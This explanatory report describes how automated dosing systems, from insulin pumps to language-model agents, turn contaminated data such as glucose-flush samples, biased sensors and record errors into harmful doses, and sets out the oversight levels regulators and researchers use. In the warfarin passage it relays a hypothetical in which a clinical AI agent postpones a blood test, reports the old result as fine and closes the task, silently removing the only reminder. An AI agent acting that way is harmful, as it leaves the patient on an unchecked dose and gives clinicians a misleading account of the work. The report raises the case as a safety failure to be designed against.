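# Automated dosing by AI systems on contaminated data: how patients can be harmed and what regulators require of human oversight

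## How automated dosing works and who makes the decision

In automated dosing, a medical system calculates a drug dose or other change in treatment and carries it out without a person approving that particular change. Some anesthesia machines and ventilators work this way, but the most familiar example is the insulin pump. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar), so they need to take it day and night. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, while too much can lower it enough to cause a seizure or death.

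A person with such a pump wears a thin sensor under the skin that estimates glucose and sends the number to a small program. The program calculates the next insulin dose, and the pump delivers it under the skin. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026), current products commonly adjust the dose every five minutes, taking into account a forecast of glucose, most often 30 to 60 minutes ahead. At that rate, the program makes 96 dosing decisions while the wearer sleeps for eight hours.

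Most people who wear automated insulin delivery systems benefit from them. Galeano and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 randomized trials in which automated delivery increased the share of time people spent in the usual target glucose range, 70 to 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), by about 11 percentage points, with no significant increase in severe low-glucose episodes.

A pump like this works in a closed loop, repeatedly measuring, computing and delivering. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls this type of device a physiologic closed-loop controlled device. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides it into a sensor, which measures something about the patient; a control algorithm, which compares the measurement with a target and computes an adjustment; and an actuator,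 here the pump, which delivers the adjusted dose. Machines that adjust an anesthetic according to brain-wave signals have the same parts, as do systems that adjust blood-pressure drugs according to the measured pressure.

The sensor often measures a stand-in for the quantity that matters. A glucose sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. An oxygen system for newborns relies on a light-based reading through the skin because continuous blood sampling may not be possible. A nurse at the bedside can consider the reading along with the patient's overall condition, while the algorithm may have only the reading. When usual care relies on a full assessment and the device will use a single measurement, the FDA asks manufacturers to identify that difference.

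### How the algorithm arrives at a dose

The oldest approach is a set of fixed rules. Designers turn a table from a clinical guideline into software, such as a table that lists how much to raise the infusion rate for each glucose range. A variant called fuzzy logic uses graded rules, which are closer to how a doctor reasons about a reading that is "slightly high and rising fast." Copying a good guideline doesn't guarantee a good controller. The FDA gives the example of a decision table that researchers tested with hourly adjustments but a device applies more often, so the patient may respond differently to the same rules.

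Feedback controllers replace the table with arithmetic. The standard form is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, and *From algorithm to alarm*, a review of insulin delivery, sets out its three ingredients: the distance from the target, the accumulated distance over time, and the speed of change. In simplified form:

insulin rate = A × (glucose − target) + B × (that gap, summed over time) + C × (rate of change of glucose)

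A, B and C are constants that the designers tune. The MiniMed 780G pump uses this family of algorithms. The weakness of these algorithms is that they mostly react, adjusting insulin after glucose has changed.

Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of how the body handles insulin and food. At each step, the software forecasts the glucose curve that would follow from various insulin schedules, picks the schedule whose curve stays closest to target, and delivers only the first portion. It repeats this when the next reading comes in. Omnipod 5, Control-IQ and CamAPS FX all work roughly like this. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, report a randomized crossover study in which a personalized predictive controller kept glucose in range 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for PID, with no significant difference in time below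 70 mg/dL. This advantage lasts only while the model matches how the patient's body responds to insulin and food.

With learned policies, software derives the dosing rule instead of a person writing it. Reinforcement learning, which attracts the most interest, searches records of past patients or a simulated patient for the actions that lead to the best long-run results. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes one such system for adjusting injected insulin in type 2 diabetes, which learned its regimen by trial and error on a patient model. Other learned controllers are more conventional. In a pilot crossover study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe, a neural network did about as well as an established predictive algorithm (86.1% of time in range against 87.5%) with a sixth of the computation.

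The newest family is language-model agents, which are built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and can take actions such as renewing a prescription. The language model in such a product does not necessarily compute the dose. UpDoc is an app that talks patients with type 2 diabetes through their insulin adjustments, and its maker bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. Its language model handles the conversation, while a locked, deterministic algorithm computes the dose, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app requires later updates to keep the dosing logic deterministic.

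People usually reserve the term AI for learned policies and language models. Engineers would class PID and predictive control as control theory, and a rule table as ordinary software. But usage changes over time, and many programs that were once called AI are now considered ordinary software. Rokach (2026) points out in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* that MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, ran on hand-written rules and was considered cutting-edge AI in its day.

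A false glucose reading can cause an overdose with any type of controller. Suppose a sleeping patient's true glucose is 100 mg/dL and the sensor reports 250. A rule table returns the dose for 250. A PID controller computes a large gap between the reading and the target and raises the insulin rate. A predictive controller starts its forecast from the wrong glucose value, and a learned policy selects whatever worked for patients who really were at 250. Unless something in the system flags the reading as implausible, all of them give insulin to a person who doesn't need it. The FDA accordingly lists the same device hazards (signal noise, an inaccurate sensor, a lost connection) for closed-loop controllers of every design. It asks for more when a manufacturer uses machine learning, including a description of the training process and the patients whose data were used. That is reasonable, since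 problems in the training records can also lead a learned policy to choose the wrong dose.

### Why a wrong dose is hard to take back

The harm from a wrong dose depends partly on the drug's therapeutic index, the gap between its effective and harmful doses. Pharmacologists often express this as the dose that is toxic to half of subjects divided by the dose that works in half. When the ratio is large, an accidental double dose may do little harm. Insulin has a narrow index, and its safe dose changes during the day. Five units that suit a plate of pasta can cause dangerously low blood sugar in the same person on an empty stomach.

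The delay in insulin's action makes this worse. Rapid-acting insulin under the skin begins to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues. A controller on a five-minute cycle therefore makes 12 to 24 further adjustments before the first dose peaks. It has to track the insulin it has delivered that hasn't acted yet, or it will keep adding more. If those doses were based on false readings, stopping the pump doesn't remove the insulin already under the skin, so the person needs sugar or a rescue drug and has to be awake or have somebody nearby.

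Warfarin, a pill that prevents blood clots, also has a narrow therapeutic index, but it acts much more slowly. Too much causes bleeding and too little lets clots form. A dose change takes days to show fully in the international normalized ratio (INR), the blood test clinicians use to adjust the dose. That leaves more time to correct a mistake but provides far fewer measurements for detecting one. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient on a stable dose who is traveling when a test is due. The software agent in charge postpones the test, continues the dose, reports that the last INR was fine, and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may delete the only reminder to test, and the patient would then keep taking warfarin based on an old INR that nobody is checking.

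### Who approves the dose

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) distinguishes three arrangements according to the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system decides and acts with no human review.

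Real cases fit these terms loosely. The sleeping pump wearer is officially on the loop, since the pump has alarms and a stop button, but isn't supervising anything until an alarm sounds. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarizes an older ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which includes a level at which the user has a limited time to veto the machine's choice. That is weaker than approval, because the machine proceeds if the user does nothing. Authors also use the terms differently. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes an agent that prepares packages of routine work for a clinician to review and uses the term "human-on-the-loop supervision," although a clinician who reviews each package before it takes effect would be in the loop by AMIA's wording.

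Liu and Liu (2026) propose a finer scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026. It has five levels of clinical autonomy, from A0 to A4, and places a system mainly by whether it can execute an action and whether a human has to authorize that action in that case. The table below roughly matches known and imagined systems to these levels. The A1 example is EndoTool IV Cloud, a hospital insulin-dosing platform. In May, Pennic (2026) reported its FDA clearance in *FDA Grants 510(k) Clearance for Glooko’s EndoTool IV Cloud Insulin Dosing Platform*.

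| Level | Name | Example | Who approves the individual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A glucose monitor that displays the reading and its trend | The person decides everything |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | EndoTool IV Cloud, which recommends an insulin dose to hospital staff | A clinician decides and acts |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | An agent that drafts an insulin order and holds it until a doctor signs | A clinician, before release |
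| A3 | Bounded delegated action | A pump that adjusts insulin overnight within preset limits | Nobody |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | A hypothetical agent that runs a patient's warfarin treatment for months, arranging tests and revising the plan | Nobody |

Automated dosing begins at the line between A2 and A3, which Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary. Beyond it, the system can act without anyone authorizing the particular case at the time. Liu and Liu rightly classify each task separately, because one device can work on both sides of the line. An insulin pump works close to A2 when its wearer enters the carbohydrates in a dinner and confirms the dose it suggests. A few hours later, the same pump works at A3 when it doses without asking for confirmation. Utah is piloting an AI agent that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven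 Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a safeguard in which physicians review the first 250 patients. Once they finish, the agent would also count as A3.

UpDoc is harder to classify. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the method of adjustment, and the software then computes each instruction without further approval from the clinician. An interviewee in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* describes this kind of delegation from the prescriber's side: "I've neatly bounded what it's allowed to do." But the patient still has to inject the insulin and could refuse, so whether a human approves the dose depends on how much the patient's consent counts as a check.

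The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu don't claim that it shows any system to be safe. They write that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks, and they don't treat A4 as the goal.

### How far automation has come

Most medical AI does not change treatment on its own. In a July 2026 analysis of the US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, Rokach found 8,532 AI-related trials registered up to the end of April 2026 and classified 184 of them, about 2%, as semi-autonomous or closed-loop, meaning the system can change treatment without mandatory human review of each decision. Of these trials, 125 concerned glucose and 10 concerned anesthesia or sedation. The others included automatic oxygen adjustment for premature infants, blood-pressure drugs during surgery, and antibiotic infusion. Most of these fields have a steady signal that a machine can follow.

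The figures are approximate because a language model assigned the autonomy levels from the registry's descriptions, and the search could find only trials whose entries gave some sign of AI. The number of registered trials also doesn't measure how widely products are used. Insulin pumps, for example, account for a modest number of trials partly because much of their testing is over and people now wear them at home.

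One of the 184 is a randomized trial of a reinforcement-learning system that doses ciprofol, an intravenous anesthetic similar to propofol, during surgical abortion. The system monitors vital signs and a measure of sedation depth and adjusts the infusion from induction through recovery, with no anesthesiologist involved in the dosing decisions. In the comparison group, experienced anesthesiologists adjust the dose. Rokach describes reinforcement learning as continuously adaptive, in contrast to a conventional programmable device. That may not be true of every such system, because developers can freeze a learned policy before it is used on patients.

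Insulin delivery is losing one of its last routine human inputs, the meal announcement. Today's systems still depend on it, though one, the iLet, needs only a rough description of the meal and no carbohydrate count. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms meant to cope with unannounced meals. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a feasibility trial in 24 adults suggesting that a new MiniMed algorithm may hold glucose targets without announcements. Under a consensus framework from October 2026, a system counts as fully closed-loop only if it performs with no mandatory announcement of meals or activity and keeps time below 54 mg/dL under 1%. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, adds that neural-network systems are already in phase 3 trials. Dropping announcements removes a burden and a source of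 error, because people miscount carbohydrates, but it also makes the algorithm more dependent on the sensor.

### From a false input to an injury

A false reading doesn't by itself hurt anyone. It may come from a drifting sensor, a mistyped weight or deliberate tampering, and in each case five things have to happen before a patient comes to harm:

1. The input is false: it does not represent the patient's true state.
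2. The system accepts it as valid.
3. The resulting dose is wrong enough to injure, whether through too much drug or too little.
4. The injury comes before later readings or built-in limits correct the dose.
5. Nobody intervenes in time.

Breaking any link in this chain protects the patient from that error, but there is limited time to break the last two. Liu and Liu, in their paper on long-running agents, use the term "recovery margin" for the remaining opportunity to put things right. It depends on the patient's physiology and on whether someone can notice the error, reach the patient and treat them. The margin may be an hour or two with insulin in the middle of the night, or days with warfarin, provided that someone takes a blood sample.

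The last four links between a false input and an injury are not independent. When the sleeper's sensor reports 250 instead of 100, the error raises the insulin dose and also keeps the low-glucose alarm quiet, because the alarm uses the same sensor. If the links were independent and each held one time in ten, only one false input in ten thousand would end in injury, but shared errors like this one make injury more likely.

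## What counts as contaminated data

Contaminated data are inputs that a dosing system treats as valid even though they don't represent the patient's true state. Inputs count as contaminated regardless of cause or blame, whether they come from a failing sensor, a typing mistake or a hacker.

Every measurement has some error, so data should count as contaminated only when the error exceeds a tolerance. Clinical laboratories already use tolerances. *Impact and frequency of IV fluid contamination on basic metabolic panel results* (Spies and Farnsworth, 2024) uses two for glucose. The first is a permitted error of 6 mg/dL, taken from US laboratory rules. The second is the reference change value, which is how far two results from one person must differ before ordinary variation can no longer plausibly explain the difference. For a rise in glucose, it is 15%. In automated dosing, the tolerance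 that matters is the error that would change the dose enough to hurt someone, which depends on the drug and the patient.

### What the term leaves out

Random noise is scatter around the true value. If a patient's glucose is steady at 100 and the sensor shows 96, 103 and 99, the errors mostly cancel, and a well-designed controller allows for them. A large spike that the controller accepts is contamination. So is sensor bias, a lasting difference between the sensor's readings and the true value. Bias is worse in one respect, because averaging more readings doesn't remove it.

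The software can detect missing data, but it can introduce an error if it fills the gap with the last value and treats that value as current. A glucose reading that was accurate at 2 a.m. may be badly wrong by 4 a.m.

Correct data can also lead to a bad dose. A controller tuned on adults may receive accurate readings from a small child and still give too much insulin. The same can happen when the kind of patient it was designed for does something the designers didn't test. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of someone who takes the recommended insulin for a meal and then exercises hard, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin and can cause dangerously low glucose. An algorithm that ignores the insulin it has already delivered will also overdose people, even with perfect readings.

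### Where the falsehood enters

| Point of entry | Example | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | Fluid from a drip mixes with a blood sample | An accurate measurement of the wrong liquid |
| Sensor | A sleeper lies on a glucose sensor | A falsely low glucose reading |
| Transmission and processing | A connection drops and the software repeats the last value | An old reading that looks current |
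| Record | Someone enters 154 pounds as 154 kilograms | A body weight more than twice the real one |
| Deliberate alteration | An attacker interferes with a sensor's wireless link | A number of the attacker's choosing |

Errors in the record are often large because they come from swapping one valid entry for another. Hospitals in some countries measure glucose in millimoles per liter (mmol/L) and in others in mg/dL, so a reading recorded in the wrong unit is off by a factor of 18. An accurate result can also be filed under the wrong patient. Language-model agents read free text, so a false sentence in the chart can cause as much harm as a false number.

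Attackers can falsify data without breaking into the wireless link. Ngabonziza and colleagues note that light, sound or electromagnetic signals can disturb the sensor itself, in which case encrypting the link won't help because the reading is false before the sensor sends it.

### Blood drawn through an arterial line

The best-documented contamination happens in the specimen. Many critically ill patients have an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery that tracks blood pressure continuously and lets staff draw blood without another needle. A pressurized bag of fluid, which should be saline, keeps the line from clotting. If someone hangs a bag of glucose solution instead, traces get into the blood samples, the glucose result comes back too high, and staff may give insulin to a patient who doesn't need it.

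It takes very little fluid. If a fraction m of the sample is flush fluid, then:

measured glucose = (1 − m) × true glucose + m × glucose in the fluid

A flush fluid of 5% glucose contains about 5,000 mg/dL of glucose. If a patient's true glucose is 100 mg/dL, a sample that is 1% flush fluid reads 149, and one that is 10% flush fluid reads 590. Spies and Farnsworth simulated this contamination in 928,742 real sets of blood results from a hospital in St. Louis. At 1% contamination with 5% glucose, most glucose results exceeded both of the study's tolerances. At 10%, every glucose result fell in the range the laboratory flags as critical, whatever the patient's true level.

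HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, reconstructed one case hour by hour in *The use of an appropriate flush fluid in arterial lines* (2022). Keith, a 66-year-old man with sepsis, entered intensive care in late 2020. A nurse connected his arterial line to saline but used the wrong tubing. His glucose was low, at 3.5 mmol/L (63 mg/dL), so a colleague fetched glucose and a doctor gave it to him through a vein. A spare bag of 10% glucose ended up next to the correct tubing. Rushing to replace the tubing, the first nurse picked up both and swapped the saline for glucose. The pressure bag then hid the label.

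The next result, at 17:25, was 19.9 mmol/L (about 360 mg/dL). This was believable because Keith had just received glucose and critically ill people often have high glucose. The reading fell to 10.2 by 21:17, then climbed to 15.1 by about 01:00. The night nurse started insulin at 02:00. The next two results were 6.0 and 7.0, within the healthy range, which would have looked like successful treatment. The one after that was 1.4. At 09:00 a nurse starting the day shift found the glucose bag and replaced it, and samples taken after that showed a glucose of 0.7 mmol/L (13 mg/dL). Staff stopped the insulin at 10:13, after about eight hours. A brain scan showed no damage. Keith died of COVID-19 later in the same hospital stay.

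The chart was also wrong about the flush fluid, which the night nurse had recorded as saline at 22:00. A program that cross-checked the glucose results against the chart would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Other patients have died. HSSIB began its work after a coroner concluded in September 2020 that a glucose flush had contributed to the death of Susan Warby, 57. *A cautionary case history* describes a patient whose arterial-line sample showed 10.6 mmol/L, well above normal, while other evidence pointed to severely low glucose. The patient's brain was short of glucose for about three hours, and the patient died nine days later with permanent brain damage.

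Between January 2005 and June 2008, the UK's National Patient Safety Agency received reports of two deaths and 82 other incidents in which staff attached the wrong fluid to an arterial line, according to Clinical Services Journal's *NPSA warns of infusion and sampling problems*. The agency told hospitals in 2008 to use only saline. According to HSSIB's summary, the Association of Anaesthetists' 2014 guideline, *Arterial line blood sampling; preventing hypoglycaemic brain injury*, recommends that hospitals store saline separately, check the bag at least once a shift, and use pressure bags with a transparent front. It also recommends a medical review before anyone starts or increases insulin based on an arterial-line sample.

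HSSIB nevertheless found 447 reports of wrong flush fluids in England and Wales in the five years to August 2021. Some involved fluids other than glucose, and better reporting may explain part of the apparent rise over earlier years. But HSSIB also cites a 2013 survey in which 30% of UK adult critical care units reported errors with glucose solutions, which suggests that many incidents go unreported. The association now lists an update of its guideline as due to start.

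Glucose from the flush fluid can contaminate an arterial blood sample even when staff sample carefully. They normally draw off and discard some fluid first to clear the tubing between the artery and the sampling port. *Glucose solutions* (2023), a safety notice from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, cites a study in which discarding five times the volume of that tubing still left clinically significant contamination in an open sampling system. Staff don't readily spot the cause, either. Patient Safety Learning's *The glucose error in arterial sampling* (2020) summarizes a simulation in which 20 staff treated a patient with persistently high glucose readings and a glucose flush. Two noticed that the flush bag was the wrong one, and the other 18 raised the insulin to levels likely to risk death.

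In all of these cases, people made the insulin decisions. A dosing program given the same results would have been less able to notice the problem, because it couldn't have inspected the bag.

### Drug levels drawn through the catheter that delivers the drug

Transplant patients take tacrolimus or ciclosporin to stop the immune system from attacking the new organ. Both drugs have a narrow therapeutic index, so doctors adjust the dose according to the level in the blood. When a patient gets the drug through a catheter in a large vein, some of it clings to the plastic and washes off into later blood samples. The measured level is then too high, as with the glucose flush, but here the danger is too little drug. A doctor or program that trusts the measurement cuts the dose, and the body may reject the organ.

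*Misleading tacrolimus concentration value in blood taken from a catheter* (2008) reports the case of a 59-year-old woman who had received a double lung transplant. Staff infused tacrolimus through one channel of her catheter and drew blood through another, after flushing the sampling channel and discarding the first 10 milliliters. Her early results were within the target range of 5 to 15 nanograms per milliliter (ng/mL). On day six, after she had switched to capsules, the result was 134.5 ng/mL, though she had no signs of poisoning. The next day, staff took two samples at the same time, and the one from the catheter measured 41.4 ng/mL while the one drawn from a vein in the usual way measured 5.1. Her true level was at the bottom of the target range, so a dose cut would have left her underprotected against organ rejection.

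A drug given through a central venous catheter can contaminate blood samples drawn from it for weeks. In a 2022 case reposted in IVTeam's *Blood sampling from central venous catheters*, a child's tacrolimus results were still falsely high 27 days after the last intravenous dose. This included results from a catheter channel that had never carried the drug.

It is less clear how common this is, at least for ciclosporin. In *Assessment of the Measurement Error in Cyclosporine Levels*, Shih, Crowther and colleagues (2018) compared 53 pairs of samples from 20 bone marrow transplant patients, with one sample in each pair from the catheter and one from a vein. The paired results agreed well overall, with a correlation of 0.91, and the researchers concluded that catheter samples give similar results. But seven pairs, or 13%, disagreed by more than the study's limit. Those seven matter more than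 the correlation for an automated system, because it would adjust each patient's dose on individual results. *Vascular Access Devices for Stem Cell Transplantation*, a 2025 review, recommends sampling from a channel that hasn't carried the drug, or from a vein if staff can't follow the full sampling protocol.

A clean sample can still give a false result if something interferes with the laboratory test. *Falsely Elevated Tacrolimus (FK506) Trough Levels in a Liver Transplant Recipient* (Garg, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 71-year-old man whose test showed 25.9 ng/mL although he was taking a very small dose of tacrolimus. His doctors stopped the drug. They suspected the test and turned to a different method only when the result was still above 20 ng/mL after seven days without the drug.

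### How often laboratories receive contaminated samples

Published estimates of how often intravenous fluid contaminates blood samples differ by a factor of about 100, largely because they depend on how thoroughly samples are checked. *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories* (Shean, Maucione and Spies, 2025) reports an average rate of 0.01% from laboratories' self-reported figures, while some experts put the rate near 1%. In one year at one hospital laboratory, routine checks caught contamination in 0.1% of basic metabolic panels (a set of eight common measurements, including glucose and potassium), while a machine-learning detector flagged 2.5%.

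Routine checks mostly catch large errors. Spies and Farnsworth estimated that the samples staff identified as contaminated typically contained 18% foreign fluid when the fluid included glucose and 24% when it didn't. A few percent of glucose solution, well below what people tend to notice, is enough to make a result misleading.

Detectors work better when they combine several measurements. Foreign fluid dilutes whatever it doesn't contain, so calcium and protein fall together while the level of the substance in the fluid rises sharply. Even a simple version of this check helps. Shean and colleagues describe a laboratory that began flagging glucose results above 800 mg/dL when the anion gap, a figure calculated from the salts in the blood, was below 15. In a true diabetic emergency the gap is usually high. The share of extreme glucose results that the laboratory labeled as contaminated rose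 from 4% to 74%.

The detector that flagged 2.5% of panels combines several models trained on real and simulated contamination. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) reports that it caught 85.8% of contaminated panels and correctly passed 99.3% of clean ones in the internal test, compared with 100% and 98.0% in the external test. Because contamination is rare, many of the detector's alarms could still be false. If 1% of 10,000 panels were contaminated, it would raise 86 correct alarms and about 69 false ones at the internal rates, or 100 correct and about 198 false at the external rates. There is no definitive test for contamination, so some of the alarms counted as false may be mild cases that the expert reviewers missed.

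*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a general-purpose chatbot model, did poorly at recognizing simulated contamination and trained staff did better. Shean and colleagues, discussing the same experiment, were more struck by how badly the human experts did. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

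In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) examined about 432,000 blood counts from 2024 at two US hospital systems and classified roughly 2% as contaminated. Dilution with IV fluid makes hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells, look low, and low hemoglobin is a common reason for a transfusion. Of the transfusions they could assess, 9% at one system and 6% at the other were potentially unnecessary. The true rate of contamination may be higher than 2%, because they set their detector to avoid false alarms, and at that setting it found only 35% to 40% of the cases that experts had identified.

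Their detector compares each count with the ones before and after it to find temporary dips. The patient may already have had the transfusion by the time the later sample arrives, so the detector is useful for auditing a hospital but can't stop a treatment in progress.

Such records can also do harm later, as training data. Suppose a diluted sample shows low hemoglobin, a doctor orders a transfusion, and the next, clean sample looks much better. Part of the improvement comes from the second sample not being diluted, but a program trained on the record would count all of it as an effect of the transfusion. Contamination at the time of use leads to the wrong treatment for one patient, but contaminated training data changes the dosing rule itself, so later patients can get the wrong treatment even when all their own readings are accurate.

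### When the sensor is at fault

Wearable sensors avoid the problems of drawing blood but have their own. The FDA's hazard list for closed-loop devices separates brief signal disturbances from persistent ones, and glucose sensors are subject to both.

Pressure on a glucose sensor causes a brief false low. When a sleeper rolls onto the sensor, the weight squeezes the tissue and restricts the flow of fluid around it. The reading drops, sometimes far enough to set off a low-glucose alarm, and recovers after the person moves. An automated pump responds to the false low by cutting insulin. This is usually safer than giving too much insulin in response to a false high, though a long or repeated interruption lets glucose rise.

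Chemical interference is more dangerous because it tends to push readings up. Many glucose sensors use an enzyme that turns glucose into hydrogen peroxide, and an electrode then measures the current the peroxide produces. Other substances can react at the electrode and add to the current. In older sensors, an ordinary dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) could raise the reading substantially. Newer designs block most of the effect at normal doses. Hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some blood cancers, still raises the readings of several widely used sensors, and their manufacturers warn patients about it. A self-test can't find the error because the sensor isn't faulty, and the error can last for hours after each dose.

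Electrical interference can contaminate the data that automated anesthesia systems use. A brain-signal monitor picks up faint voltages from the forehead and converts them into a number, commonly from 0 to 100, where lower means deeper anesthesia. Voltages from forehead muscles, or from the electrical tools surgeons use to cut tissue and seal blood vessels, can raise the number. A controller that treats the rise as a sign of waking will give more anesthetic to someone already deeply unconscious. The anesthetic ketamine can also raise the number without making the patient any more awake. The monitor still records brain activity correctly, but the data are contaminated by the definition used here because the number no longer represents depth of anesthesia, which is the measurement the controller needs.

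### A hard case: pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates how much of the blood's hemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Manufacturers calibrate this estimate against arterial blood samples from volunteers. Skin pigment affects the light, and the devices tend to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. The average error is modest, but a patient whose true oxygen saturation is dangerously low, at 87%, might show 92%.

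One can reasonably argue that this isn't contaminated data. Nothing has broken, nobody has entered a wrong number, and the device may meet the accuracy standard it was designed for. The problem also resembles that of the controller tuned on adults, because a calibration group with few dark-skinned volunteers doesn't represent everyone who will use the device.

Unlike the child's glucose readings, which were accurate, the oximeter's reading is false. A ventilator that automatically adjusts oxygen to keep the reading at 92% would leave this patient's true oxygen saturation at 87% without detecting a problem. When the error is large enough to change treatment, the reading meets the definition of contaminated data, even though the device is working as designed. The drawback of such a broad definition is that it covers both design limitations and sabotage, which differ greatly in who is responsible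 and what they should do about it.

The error matters more in a closed loop, where the algorithm has no input showing that a patient with a reading of 92% is breathless. When manufacturers build an already marketed sensor into a closed-loop device, the FDA recommends that they review the sensor's recalls and problem reports and describe how its capabilities differ when it controls treatment directly. A fixed correction for skin tone wouldn't be enough, because the error also varies among people with similar skin. Subtracting the same few points from everyone in a group would make some readings less accurate.

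## How a false reading becomes a harmful dose

The gap between the oximeter's 92% and the patient's true 87% comes from a simple subtraction that works for any closed-loop system. The controller changes the dose until the reading reaches the target, so if a sensor always reads too high by an amount b:

reading = true value + b

true value, once the system settles = target − b

In the main trial of the Omnipod 5 insulin pump, the target glucose that people chose most often was 110 mg/dL, according to the FDA's summary of the pump's dosing software. If the sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high at that setting, the wearer's true glucose settles at 60 while the screen shows 110, and a glucose of 60 is low enough to need treatment.

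Suppose a glucose sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high, true glucose starts at 110, and the pump's target is also 110. Each hour the pump gives enough insulin to close half the gap between the reading and the target. Over four hours, the reading falls from 160 to 135, 123, 116 and 113, while true glucose falls from 110 to 85, 73, 66 and 63. Anyone watching the screen would see a high glucose coming down toward the target.

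A weaker controller would do less damage. Let k be the number of mg/dL by which the controller lowers glucose for every 1 mg/dL that the reading stays above target. If glucose would have settled at U without those adjustments, then:

true value = U − k × (true value + b − target)

Solving this for the true value shows that a share k/(1 + k) of the sensor's error reaches the patient. When k is 1, that is half, so an error of 50 lowers glucose by 25. When k is 9, it is 90%, and glucose falls by 45. A lower k passes on less of the error but also corrects less of any outside disturbance, leaving 1/(1 + k) of it. If something would raise glucose by 100, the controller leaves 50 of that rise when k is 1 and 10 when k is 9. The two shares always add up to one, so a designer who has only the sensor's readings can't reduce both. PID controllers eventually pass on the whole bias, because their accumulated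 term keeps raising the dose for as long as any gap remains.

### What a real pump does with a biased sensor

Many products aim for a range instead of a single number, which changes the result somewhat. Control-IQ, the dosing software in Tandem's insulin pumps, for example, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and normally aims for 112.5 to 160 mg/dL, according to the FDA's decision memorandum, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes. MPO (2020), a trade magazine, lists the forecasts that trigger each Control-IQ action. The last column below shows what true glucose would be if the sensor read 50 mg/dL too high and glucose were steady.

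| What the pump does | Forecast that triggers it (mg/dL) | True glucose at that point (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops background insulin | Below 70 | Below 20 |
| Reduces background insulin | Below 112.5 | Below 62.5 |
| Increases background insulin | Above 160 | Above 110 |
| Gives a correction dose | Above 180 | Above 130 |

The pump would stop background insulin only when true glucose fell below 20, and most people would be unconscious well before that. Still, the range gives some protection. The bias lowers it to between 62.5 and 110, and a wearer whose background rate suits them could stay at 100 without harm. Much of that protection disappears at night, because Sleep mode narrows the range to 112.5 to 120 and the pump would hold true glucose between 62.5 and 70.

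### A single dose

A large error can do its damage in one dose. The usual formula for a correction dose is:

units = (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose. Suppose it is 50 mg/dL, the target is 110, and the sensor reads 300 when true glucose is 120. The formula gives 3.8 units instead of the correct 0.2. The extra 3.6 units would lower glucose by 180, the size of the sensor's error. The calculated result is a glucose of minus 70, which is impossible, and the body also releases stored sugar when glucose falls, but the dose is still several times what it would take to cause a seizure.

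When Control-IQ forecasts glucose above 180, it calculates the correction to 110 and delivers 60% of it, at most once an hour. NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026) gives the same threshold, target and percentage for the current version, Control-IQ+. If the forecast is 300, the pump delivers 2.28 units. With accurate readings it would have given no correction, since 120 is well below the threshold. Those 2.28 units could lower glucose by 114, from 120 to 6, so the 60% limit alone wouldn't protect this person.

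The hourly limit helps less than one might expect if the error lasts. According to Cambridge University Hospitals' guide to the pump, the software subtracts insulin that hasn't acted yet. Suppose the forecast stays at 300, and three quarters of each dose is still to act after one hour and half after two. The second dose is then 1.25 units and the third is 1.03. In two hours the pump has given 4.56 units in corrections, more than the full dose that the 60% limit was supposed to prevent. Without the subtraction, it would have given 6.84. The real doses would probably be smaller, because a forecast that allowed for the earlier insulin would be below 300.

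Control-IQ also gives no automatic correction doses in Sleep mode, according to an instruction sheet reposted in Manuals+'s *Control-IQ Technology*. So if the wearer has Sleep mode on overnight, a false high reading can add insulin only through the background rate, which works more slowly.

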